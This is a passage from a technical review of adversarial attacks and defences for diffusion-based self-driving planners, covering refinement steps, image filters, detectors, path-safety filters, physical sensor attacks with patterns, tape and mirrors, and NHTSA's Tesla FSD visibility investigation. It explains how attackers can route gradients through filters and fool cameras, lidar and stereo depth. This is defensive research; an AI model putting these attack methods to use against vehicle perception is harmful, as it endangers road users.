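Holtz and colleagues argue from their result that a planner can use few steps without truncated diffusion. They also call DiffusionDrive's training faulty because it adds noise to the anchors but has the network recover the human driver's path. DiffusionDrive does have this mismatch, but it still plans well. The two planners' scores come from different benchmarks.

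Holtz and colleagues also trained a version of their planner that regresses the path in a single pass, to see what diffusion contributes. When both were trained on a smaller dataset, the single-pass version completed 57.4% of routes and the diffusion version 59.4%. With diffusion, collisions with other road users and missed red lights or stop signs fell from 0.45 to 0.42 per route, but lane departures and collisions with fixed objects rose from 0.06 to 0.09. With more training data, the diffusion version's success rate kept rising steadily while the single-pass version's gains slowed.

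### Planners that need only one step

Several recent planners learn to produce a path in one step from the start. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFuser*, do this with a method called MeanFlow. Ordinary flow matching, a relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the velocity at which a noisy path should move at each moment. If this velocity changes along the way, one large step with the initial velocity ends in the wrong place. MeanFlow trains the network to predict the average velocity over the whole process:

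final path = starting path + average velocity × 1.

For example, suppose a waypoint should stay still for the first half of the process and then move 2 m to the left. A single step at the initial velocity, which is zero, leaves it where it started, while a single step at the average velocity moves it the full 2 m.

MeanFuser draws its starting paths from several clusters of random noise, each centred on a typical driving pattern. It scored 89.0 on NAVSIM using only cameras, while DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 using cameras and lidar. MeanFuser ran at 59 frames per second, 1.55 times DiffusionDrive's speed on the same hardware. The difference in score could be chance, but MeanFuser matched DiffusionDrive on this benchmark with one refinement step instead of two.

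*FeasibleFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses MeanFlow to generate paths together with a prediction of where the car would fit safely. A learned ranker then chooses among the paths. *Vault* (2026), another one-step planner, warns that NAVSIM scores do not establish safe behaviour in real traffic.

The evidence on harder scenes is less clear. *WAM-Flow* (2025) shows examples of acceptable one-step paths in simple scenes and reasonable five-step paths in more complex ones, but these examples don't show how often one step fails. According to Wang and colleagues, the planner GoalFlow needs five steps for its best result, whereas *GoalFlow* (2025) describes the planner's performance as robust to the number of steps. Both claims can be true if the extra steps improve the result only slightly.

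### Do fewer steps make a planner harder to attack?

DiffusionDrive uses only two refinement steps (K = 2) and still lost 60% of its PDM score under the DERAIL attack, so a planner with very few steps can be fragile. GTRS-DP, which uses many more steps, lost 80%, but the two planners also differ in their encoders and candidates, so the gap can't be attributed to K.

The recurrence in K gives a larger bound for more steps, but the number of steps may not itself affect sensitivity. Suppose a one-step network exactly reproduces the output of a 20-step planner for every image and every starting path. Both planners then respond identically to every perturbation, even though the bound for the 20-step planner may be far larger. Real one-step planners are not exact copies, so tests are needed to determine whether they are more or less sensitive.

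Fewer steps might help the attacker. To compute a gradient, the attack has to work backwards through every refinement step, which takes more memory and computing time as the number of steps, K, grows. Bouzidi and colleagues had to simplify GTRS-DP for this reason. A many-step planner could therefore look more robust only because the search for a harmful perturbation stopped too early.

In *DiffuseDef* (2024), a study of text classifiers, raising the number of denoising steps from 1 to 30 increased accuracy under attack from 58% to 65% and the number of queries the attacker needed from 430 to 780. These steps can remove part of the perturbation because they denoise the internal features that the attack has altered, whereas a diffusion planner denoises only the path and is guided by the altered features at every step.

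The robot manipulation results show that measuring robustness by the loss in performance can mislead. With one refinement step, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of standard scenes and 80.5% of scenes with random variations. With 16 steps, the rates were 94.3% and 92.9%. The robot failed nearly three times as often in the varied scenes with one step as with 16, even though one step looks more robust when judged only by the drop in success rate. Comparisons of planners under attack should therefore report collision rates as well as percentage losses.

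### An experiment that changes only K

BevAD would be a good planner for a direct test because its weights are public and it drives equally well with 2, 5 and 10 steps. If its performance under attack varied with the number of steps, a difference in normal driving would be unlikely to explain it. Researchers could also run DiffusionDrive with one, two and three steps to test how K affects the choice among candidates, which BevAD can't show because it generates a single path.

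Researchers should run a new, thorough search for each value of K, computing the attack's gradient through all K refinement steps. They should then test each perturbation at the other values of K. If a perturbation designed for two steps harms the ten-step planner more than the one designed for ten, the ten-step search did not find the worst case.

Bouzidi and colleagues ran DiffusionDrive with a fixed random seed, so its output was the same each time for a given image. A planner that draws new starting noise for every plan may be harder to attack, because one perturbation has to work for many starting paths. Testing with both fixed and new noise would separate this effect from that of K.

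Results for scenes with two good options should be reported separately, because the two-destination calculation suggests that K matters most there. Distinguishing a collision rate of 38% from one of 33% by two standard errors would take about 730 independent scenes for each value of K, though fewer may be enough if every setting uses the same scenes.

### Training the denoiser to withstand perturbations

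Bouzidi and colleagues mention "perturbation-aware denoising" as an alternative to fewer refinement steps, but they do not specify or test a method. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for image generators. They perturb the noisy image during training and teach the network to correct for the change.

Ordinary adversarial training would ask for the same output with and without the perturbation, but this is the wrong goal for a network that estimates noise. If a pixel contains noise of 0.5 and a perturbation adds 0.1, the correct estimate is 0.6. A network that still answers 0.5 leaves the extra 0.1 in the image. Briglia and colleagues therefore add this penalty to the usual training loss:

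λ × ‖ε(x + δ) − [ε(x) + δ]‖².

Here x is the noisy image, ε(x) is the network's noise estimate, δ is the perturbation in the same units as the noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find δ, the method starts from a random perturbation and takes one gradient step. The permitted size of δ shrinks as the image becomes cleaner.

The method takes about 2.5 times as long to train but adds no time when the network runs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it worsened FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) from 7.2 to 28.7. When strong noise had corrupted 90% of the training images, however, it improved FID from 102.7 to 24.8. When the number of steps was reduced to 300, the robust network's FID was 37.9, compared with 224.4 for the ordinary network.

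Briglia and colleagues also attacked the image during generation. When they perturbed 750 of the 1,000 steps with a repeated gradient search, the robust network's FID (lower is better) was 98.1 and the ordinary network's was 200.3. With 250 steps attacked, the robust network's FID was 22.7, better than the 28.7 reported for it on CIFAR-10 without an attack. If both figures describe the same network, the attack was far from the worst case.

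This training makes the predicted clean image less sensitive to changes in the current noisy one. In a planner, it would lower P_τ, the response of the predicted path to the current path. A camera attack works through the features instead, and the training doesn't directly lower P_Z, the response to those. A version for driving could compare the predicted clean paths for original features Z and attacked features Z′:

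λ × ‖f(τ, Z′) − f(τ, Z)‖².

Here f is the predicted clean path, and τ is the same noisy path in both cases. Requiring the same output is correct this time because the attack doesn't change the safe path. A planner with a scoring head would need a similar penalty on the differences between candidates' scores.

No published study appears to have tried either penalty in a driving planner. A robotics experiment in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) comes closer to the second, adding random noise to the camera images and other observations in half of the training samples. This did not appear to help a robot clean a table. But the experiment involved no attacks, and random noise is much easier to withstand than a designed perturbation, so the result is weak evidence on whether adversarial training of the denoiser would work.

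### Giving the planner a coarser map

Holtz and colleagues also varied how much of the scene the planner reads. Their encoder produces a bird's-eye-view map of 100 by 100 cells. A mask hides the outer fifth on each side, and a learned layer then merges square blocks of cells into coarser ones. They ran this experiment on the version that regresses its path in one pass, so refinement steps do not affect the results.

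| Map available to the planner | Driving score | Success rate | Average path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100, no mask | 66.9 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60, masked | 72.4 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30, masked and merged | 75.0 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15, masked and merged | 82.6 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12, masked and merged | 66.4 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Merging blocks of 4 by 4 cells worked best, while blocks of 5 by 5 removed most of the gain. The best planner and the unmasked one had almost the same error on recordings, so an open-loop test would not have shown the difference of 21 percentage points between their success rates.

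Holtz and colleagues think that the full map lets the planner memorise landmarks that happened to accompany certain actions in training. Without masking or merging, the planner's attention often landed on distant or hidden cells that were irrelevant to the driving task. Masking the outer cells only after training, with the network's weights unchanged, still raised the success rate to 41.4%, which supports their explanation.

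The encoder still needs fine detail. When Holtz and colleagues trained it to produce a 25 by 25 map directly, the success rate was 40.4%, even though the planner read the same number of cells as in the best version. Lane departures and collisions with fixed objects rose from 0.06 to 0.41 per route.

On NAVSIM, removing the mask lowered BevAD's PDM score from 86.6 to 85.9, and removing the merging lowered it to 85.6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though both are in the same direction as the simulator results. The planner's errors also cannot accumulate in NAVSIM, and a coarser map may help most when they do.

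The Bench2Drive results measure how well the planner recovers from its own errors, not how well it resists attacks. Another training method that Holtz and colleagues tested targets this recovery directly. It shifts the map sideways by up to 0.75 m and rotates it by up to 22.5 degrees, then moves the correct path to match. Without it, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 33.6%, while the error on recordings rose by only 4 cm. The method doesn't teach the planner to tolerate a badly calibrated camera, because the encoder receives the correct camera geometry for the shifted map.

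A coarser map might reduce the effect of random noise but do little against an attack. If merging averaged 16 cells, independent errors would typically shrink to a quarter of their size, but an attack that shifted all 16 in the same direction by the same amount would shift the average by that full amount. The learned merging layer could do better or worse than averaging. BevAD's planner can also read the original fine map near its intended path, so a perturbation there could bypass the coarse map.

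## Tests of filters and checks around the planner

Some defences don't require retraining the planner, so they could also protect planners already in use. Engineers can clean the camera images before they reach the network, add a detector that raises an alarm when images look altered, or check the planned path before the car follows it.

### Cleaning the images

Bouzidi and colleagues tested three simple filters against their DERAIL attack. Colour jitter randomly shifts brightness and colour, smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, and the noise filter adds a random value to each pixel. The attack changed the front camera image by up to 8/255, and the filters then processed all three camera images. The table gives the percentage fall in the PDM score.

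| Planner | No filter | Colour jitter | Smoothing | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8 | 45.9 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| GTRS-Dense | 46.6 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 50.9 |

Under attack, smoothing lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2% and its rate of leaving the drivable area from 26.4% to 7.9%. Without an attack, these rates were 0.9% and 1.6%. The filters did little for the GTRS planners, and noise raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 37.3% to 41.2%. The test seems to cover only ten logs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

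Bouzidi and colleagues describe no attack designed to get past the filters, so their results probably overstate the protection. For example, smoothing that averages each 3 by 3 block of pixels shrinks a checkerboard pattern of +8 and −8 levels to less than one level, but it leaves a pattern with the same sign across a wide area at full strength. An attacker who includes the filter in the gradient calculation will tend to find such broad patterns. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions of it, a common technique that *Keep It Real* (2025) describes.

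*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters on AI agents that work from full-resolution page images. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0% if the attacker didn't know about the filter and 8.3% if the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. These agents do a very different task from driving, but the filters are similar, and they would be no harder for an attacker to include in the gradient when the target is a planner.

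Diffusion models can clean images more thoroughly. They add some noise to the image and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. *Keep It Real* calls the amount of computation this takes a major drawback, and a planner running at 45 frames per second has only 22 milliseconds for each frame. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* points out that all such filters assume that a perturbation looks unlike a natural image. Its attack, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on real driving scenes, so the altered image has no unnatural pattern for a filter to remove.

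Filters also damage unaltered images. In the 3 by 3 example, a lane marking one pixel wide loses two thirds of its contrast. Bouzidi and colleagues don't report how their filters affect driving without an attack. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, JPEG compression and noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 3.0 and 3.4 points respectively. If smoothing lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 3 points out of 100 on unaltered scenes and recovered the 23 points seen under attack, it would raise the average score only when attackers altered more than about 12% of scenes.

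### Detecting altered images

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the three camera attacks they had tested in the CARLA simulator. Those tests did not alter the lidar data. The table gives some of the driving scores.

| Attack on the cameras | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
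| False objects in every frame, 8/255 | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Severe stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

TransFuser lost nearly two thirds of its score when every 11th frame was blurred, which at 20 frames per second is fewer than two frames a second. The individual figures are unreliable, though. Scores such as 36.0 are exact products of CARLA's penalty factors (0.6 × 0.6 for two collisions with vehicles), so each seems to come from a single drive. This would explain why stripes in every fourth frame badly harmed InterFuser but did not harm TransFuser.

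The detector uses a small network to turn each image from the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap, into 64 numbers. One attention module then checks for disagreement between the cameras, and another checks for abrupt changes from the previous frame. The detector outputs one of four labels: normal, blur, false objects or stripes.

Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on one simulated route and tested it on another. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was right 98.1% of the time but raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the normal samples. A car that checks 20 frames a second would get a false alarm every two seconds at that rate.

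Even zero false alarms in 1,780 samples is weak evidence for a car that checks 72,000 frames an hour. The true rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about one false alarm every 30 seconds. A real car also encounters dirt, glare and sudden darkness in tunnels, which can make cameras disagree or frames change abruptly.

The detector's perfect score also doesn't show that it would notice a new attack, because its training data contained the same three attacks as the test. Sahu and colleagues tried methods that flag unusual images without being trained on particular attacks, but these detected only the blur and could not separate the other two attacks from normal images. The researchers didn't test the detector against a pattern like DERAIL's.

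They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that sound waves and electromagnetic interference are too imprecise to fool the planner and the detector at the same time. This is plausible for those attacks, but someone who can edit the digital image could search for a pattern that fools both.

### After an alarm

Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they leave this for future work. The detector therefore never influenced the car in their driving tests, and the number of crashes it would prevent is unknown.

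An immediate stop isn't always safe, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. It would also let attackers stop cars just by setting off the detector. For a single suspicious frame, the car could keep following its last trusted plan. At 15 m/s it travels 0.75 m per frame, a small part of a four-second path. If the alarm continued, the car would have to slow down and rely on other sensors.

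Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false stops but uses up braking distance. *AdROD* (2026) reports this problem in simulations of a car approaching a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it. One version of its defence confirms an attack only after losing track of the sign for several frames, and this delay used up more of the stopping distance at high speed. For example, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 4.5 m during a three-frame wait at 20 frames per second.

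### Correcting the path

A geometric filter places the car's outline at each point of the planned path and compares it with the predicted positions of other road users. A kinematic filter tests whether the path requires more acceleration, braking or steering than the car can manage. If a path fails, the system can try the candidate with the next highest score, brake, or correct the path.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, correct the path by changing only the speed. Their method treats each vehicle as a line along its length and calculates the shortest distance between the two lines. Subtracting a safety distance gives the spare gap, h. The filter then requires

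rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is a limit that falls to zero as the gap closes. In the simplest case, with α(h) equal to h per second, a car with 5 m to spare may approach at up to 5 m/s, and one with 1 m to spare at up to 1 m/s. The filter picks the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies this rule for every relevant neighbour. It keeps the planned steering so that the car doesn't avoid one vehicle by swerving into another lane.

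PC-Diffuser applies this correction at every refinement step of a diffusion planner. It simulates how a real car would follow the predicted clean path, corrects the speed, adds noise back and passes the result to the next step. The network can then adapt the rest of the path to the lower speed.

Ku and Lyu prove that a speed satisfying the rule always exists, since a stationary car doesn't close the gap. But the proof leaves out the other vehicle's motion, and a stationary car can still be hit. It also lets the speed drop to zero instantly, which no brakes can do. The method's safety therefore has to be judged from tests.

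The tests used nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, in which other vehicles react to the car. Ku and Lyu took a standard set of scenes and kept the 68 in which the ordinary Diffusion Planner crashed, about 7% of the set. PC-Diffuser crashed in 7 of these scenes (10.29%). They attribute many of the remaining crashes to simulated cars that crowd the planner's car from all sides.

Choosing scenes because the planner crashed in them exaggerates the benefit, since some crashes would probably disappear after any change, or even on a second run. With five other safety methods, the same planner still crashed in 74 to 89% of the scenes. (These percentages fit a set of 70 scenes, not 68, but this hardly affects the comparison.) If those methods did little more than disturb the planner, chance would account for at most about a quarter of the improvement.

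A test set made up only of crashes also can't show whether a filter causes new crashes in other scenes. Average scores on the full test sets are reassuring, rising from 0.83 to 0.88 on the standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a set of 280 hard scenes. The score on the 68 crash scenes rose from 0 to 0.59, which alone would raise the standard average by about 0.04. The other 93% of scenes in the standard set therefore scored about the same as before, on average.

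PC-Diffuser's main drawback is its running time, which is five times that of the original planner. It produces only two plans per second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between plans. Correcting only the final path takes 1.5 times as long as the original planner and leaves a collision rate of 16.9%. For a real car, this faster version may well be safer.

### The filter's own view of the road

The simulator gave PC-Diffuser the true positions of other vehicles. A camera-only car would have to estimate those positions from the same images that an attacker can alter. If a perturbation removes a stopped car from the bird's-eye-view features, a filter that relies on those features will allow a path straight into the car. If the perturbation only makes a 5 m gap look like 10 m, the speed limit in the earlier example doubles. PC-Diffuser also uses the planner's forecasts to select which neighbouring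 vehicles to check, so an attack that alters those forecasts could leave a vehicle unchecked.

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary perception errors affect a collision check. ARGUS predicts the motion of the car and its neighbours for three seconds and looks for overlaps. After enough warnings, a rule-based driver takes over until the danger has passed. The researchers added ARGUS to three planners on Bench2Drive, once with positions from a separate camera network and once with true positions.

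| Planner | Driving score: alone | Camera positions | True positions | Collisions per km: alone | Camera positions | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 43.3 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Most of the benefit remained despite ordinary camera errors. Using true positions instead of camera estimates reduced collisions further but left about four per kilometre, so many of the remaining crashes must come from wrong motion predictions, late takeovers or the rule-based driver. The rule-based driver's settings include a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a real version would have to brake earlier.

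These results don't settle the objection, because ordinary errors are not chosen to hide the one vehicle in the car's path. DERAIL's patterns transferred poorly between planners with different encoders, which suggests a separate camera network might still detect a vehicle the planner has missed. But an attacker who knew the weights of both networks could design one pattern against both. ARGUS's safety guarantee assumes accurate perception, and its developers did not test it against attacks. No published study appears to have run a DERAIL-style attack on a planner with an output filter.

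A filter can also allow for altered images explicitly. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate every position a network could have reported if an attacker had changed each pixel by up to ε. Their filter then chooses an action that is safe for all of them. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, an attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected one stayed on it, including in 100,000 simulated variations. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

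The guarantee holds only if the range of possible positions is small enough, which the system has to check as it runs. The runway images had 128 pixels, compared with 262,144 in DiffusionDrive's camera strip, and the aircraft only had to track its own position and heading. The difficulty of the safety calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities tracked, and a street contains many moving road users. A wide range of possible positions would also make the car very cautious. If a perturbation of 8/255 is enough to hide a pedestrian from the network, the filter has to treat every apparently empty road as if it might contain a pedestrian.

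### Lidar and radar

A camera attack doesn't change the distances that lidar measures, so a lidar-based filter could detect a car that the attack has hidden from the planner. However, the filter must process the lidar data separately from the camera images. DiffusionDrive, TransFuser and InterFuser all crashed during camera attacks even though their lidar data was unaltered. Their networks combine the lidar data with the images before planning, which lets errors from the images affect the plan.

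A simple independent check would count the lidar points in the space the car is about to drive through. But lidar leaves gaps between its layers of beams. Layers 1 degree apart are 0.9 m apart at 50 m, so a low obstacle can lie between them. Sahu and colleagues note that lidar also detects dark and shiny objects poorly and works less well in bad weather. Radar works in the dark and in rain, but wood is almost transparent to it, and metal amplifies its signal.

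Neither sensor replaces a camera for reading traffic lights or lane markings. A lidar check would therefore help more against collisions than against road departures. Detecting departures would require an accurate map and a reliable position. The GPS rule that Wong and colleagues studied is one such check on the route.

Attackers can also interfere with lidar, for example by making it report objects that aren't there. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates the resulting errors and tests three simple safeguards. The controller brakes hard only after an obstacle has persisted for a short time, limits abrupt changes in braking, and slows down when detections become unstable. The first two safeguards would also delay braking for a real obstacle that appears suddenly. But to cause a collision, an attacker has to hide the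 obstacle from both the planner and the filter, which is harder with two kinds of sensor than with one.

### Learned safety scores and fixed checks

DERAIL made GTRS-Dense collide in 26% of cases and GTRS-Aug in 45%, even though both have learned safety heads. GTRS-DP, which has none, collided in 51%. The safety heads use the same features as the rest of the planner, so one perturbation can make an unsafe path look more human-like and less dangerous.

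A fixed check calculates whether two shapes overlap, so an attack can defeat it only by corrupting the positions or the predicted motion. Engineers can measure those errors and add a margin for them. ARGUS, for example, gradually enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles, up to twice their size. Engineers cannot add a margin in metres to a learned collision score in a comparable way.

Some fixed checks don't need obstacle positions. A kinematic filter uses only the planned path and the car's own motion, which a camera attack doesn't change. The attack on GTRS-Dense raised the share of uncomfortable plans, those with excessive acceleration or jerk, from 0.9% to 43.3%, and a kinematic filter could catch many of these. It would help DiffusionDrive much less. Under attack, 38.4% of DiffusionDrive's plans ended in a collision but only 3.8% were uncomfortable, so most of the colliding paths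 were smooth.

Fixed rules can make a car too cautious. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's better results under attack to its safety controller, but they also blame the controller for unnecessary stops. Even without an attack, these stops made the car run out of time after 74% of the route. In *PC-Diffuser*, applying the rule to every nearby vehicle instead of only the relevant ones lowered the score on the crash scenes from 0.59 to 0.47.

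A planner with thousands of candidate paths can combine fixed checks with learned scores. The check first removes every path that would hit a known obstacle, and the scoring head then chooses among the rest. An attack on the scores could still lead to a poor choice, but it couldn't restore a path that the check had removed. The check would not protect against an obstacle missing from its data.

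## Physical tests and the record of cars on the road

Researchers mostly use simulation to test how an attack affects a whole driving system, because real tests are expensive and dangerous. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), the programme of a vehicle security conference, includes Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues' guide to building a real test car with open-source driving software.

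A simulator can run the same scene with and without a perturbation, so any difference in the car's path must come from the perturbation. On a test track, the light and the car's exact position change between runs. A simulator can also repeat the scene thousands of times, at speeds where nobody would risk a real collision.

A real test includes effects that a simulator may leave out or get wrong, such as lens flare, automatic exposure and brake delays. The patches in the DERAIL study, for example, were never printed or filmed with a real camera. But studies usually include only a few real tests. If a car completes ten runs without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

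### Patterns that mislead distance estimates

Some cars and robots measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the disparity, which is how many pixels the point shifts between them. The distance is then

distance = f × B / disparity,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, a disparity of 30 pixels means that the point is 10 m away. If the point lies on a fence whose bars repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels fit almost as well, and the software may report 15 or 7.5 m.

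University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team, in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed facility. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving car's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no distances, speeds or braking rates, so it is better evidence of a perception error than of a change in the driven path. Rampazzi says ordinary objects with regular spacing can accidentally cause the same error.

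Her team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. For AI systems, they changed the models to remove the cause instead of adding more training examples.

Repeating a patch doesn't always distort the depth estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the estimate for a plain repeated patch 7 m away was 7.1 m. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a small ground vehicle that drove towards two patches and stopped 2 m away, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no lidar, so the reference distances also came from the images. For a car, errors at longer distances matter more. At 10 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs over 8 m to stop, so an error that appears only at 2 m comes too late to affect whether it stops in time.

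*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tests a complete driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo. When an ordinary vehicle was ahead, the Apollo car slowed down and changed lanes, but the paper reports severe safety risks when the vehicle ahead carried an adversarial texture.

UniAD and DiffusionDrive don't match pairs of images in this way, so these results don't apply to them directly. The results are more relevant to a geometric filter that gets its distances from stereo cameras.

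### Tape, mirrors and false shadows

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the VehicleSec conference. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to place a particular tape over the car's lidar or camera. The conference paper's title suggests that the attack acts like a calibration error, making everything appear in a slightly wrong direction.

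This type of attack weakens the case for using lidar to check the cameras. Someone who can reach one sensor on a parked car can often reach the other. If both views shifted by the same angle, the sensors would still agree, and the car would need a map or some other reference to detect the error.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to deceive lidar without touching the car or emitting any signal. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents a defence against a roadside mirror board that makes an obstacle seem to stand in the car's path. The board can reflect either a parked vehicle or the approaching car itself. A mirror that faces the car squarely makes the car's reflection appear twice as far away as the mirror and approach at twice the car's speed. A filter that uses closing speed could therefore brake harder for the reflection than for a real parked car.

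The likely harm is a rear-end collision after needless braking. *MirrorGuard* also considers attackers who know the defence's design and every setting.

Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, attack lidar object detection with false shadows, which are areas that return no laser light. They report results at 1 to 14 m and a 100% success rate for their defence. A car at 15 m/s covers 14 m in less than a second, so the attack probably matters most in slow traffic, unless a brief false detection is enough to make the car brake hard.

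### From a misread road to a changed path

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on cars' vision, most of which target perception. In one experiment, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and the software read the sign as 80 km/h. Other attacks use reflective patches that work only in a car's headlights, or posters on the road surface that make a detector report nonexistent objects. The attack most relevant to learned planners places objects in the scene to disrupt detectors that use a bird's-eye view, since these planners use similar features.

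The UniAD experiment in *RobustE2E* showed that a perception error doesn't necessarily change the path much. Similarly, misreading a speed limit sign might not affect a car that takes its limit from a map.

Attacks on lane centring, a common form of driver assistance, have a more direct effect. These systems steer between the lane markings they detect, so an error in the detected lane soon becomes a steering error. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Sato and colleagues in which road patches designed to look like dirt shifted the detected lane to the left, and the vehicle steered left. At 25 m/s, a car turned two degrees off course moves sideways at 0.87 m/s. At that rate, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane would reach the line in about a second, which leaves the driver little time to react.

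*Beyond the Glow* (Mitra, MohajerAnsari and colleagues) examines attacks that use luminescent lane markers, which are meant to make lanes easier to see at night. Learned planners respond to lane markings too, but their output also depends on the rest of the scene, so results from lane centring can't show how far a learned planner would steer off course.

### Glare, fog and dust on public roads

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Teslas that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Transport Topics reported that this step could provide the basis for a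 recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's FSD includes software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes, and in each of those FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

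Tesla started developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's opening notice for the engineering analysis adds six more recent incidents to examine.

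In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound. It also asked how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility and whether this made the system miss more real hazards. Raising an alarm threshold usually prevents some false alarms but also means that more real problems are missed.

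Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September to complete eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The memo appears to be the latest public document in the investigation. None of the four documents concludes that FSD has a safety defect.

### What the crash records leave out

The table compares NHTSA's March findings with the information it requested in July.

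| Missing information | March 2026 findings | Requested in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | No figure | Miles per month, by driving mode and car model |
| Software | No version for individual crashes | FSD version, firmware and two specific updates for each crash |
| Warnings | Late or absent | Number and type of alerts, and time from the last alert to the crash |
| Source of the fault | FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead in some crashes | Videos, data logs and drawings of the planned path |

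Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the distance driven. Nine crashes would mean one every 111,000 miles if cars using FSD had covered a million miles in poor visibility, but one every 11 million miles if they had covered 100 million. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Tesla said its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, but it includes driving without FSD and in clear weather.

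Even complete answers from Tesla wouldn't give the rate. NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by weather or software version, and the period its request covers starts in July 2024, after the fatal crash of November 2023.

The crash count is also uncertain. NHTSA includes any crash in poor visibility if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it, so the count may include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. But NHTSA also says that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. A 2026 letter to the agency, published by Senator Markey's office, warns that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. The most severe crashes may therefore be the most likely to go unreported.

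NHTSA's finding that FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead suggests a perception failure, but it doesn't identify which part failed. The encoder may have missed the vehicle, or a tracking module may have dropped it even though the internal features still represented it. In an end-to-end network, the planner uses those features, so it might still brake for a vehicle that the tracking module has dropped. Comparing the planned path with the video could help investigators distinguish these failures.

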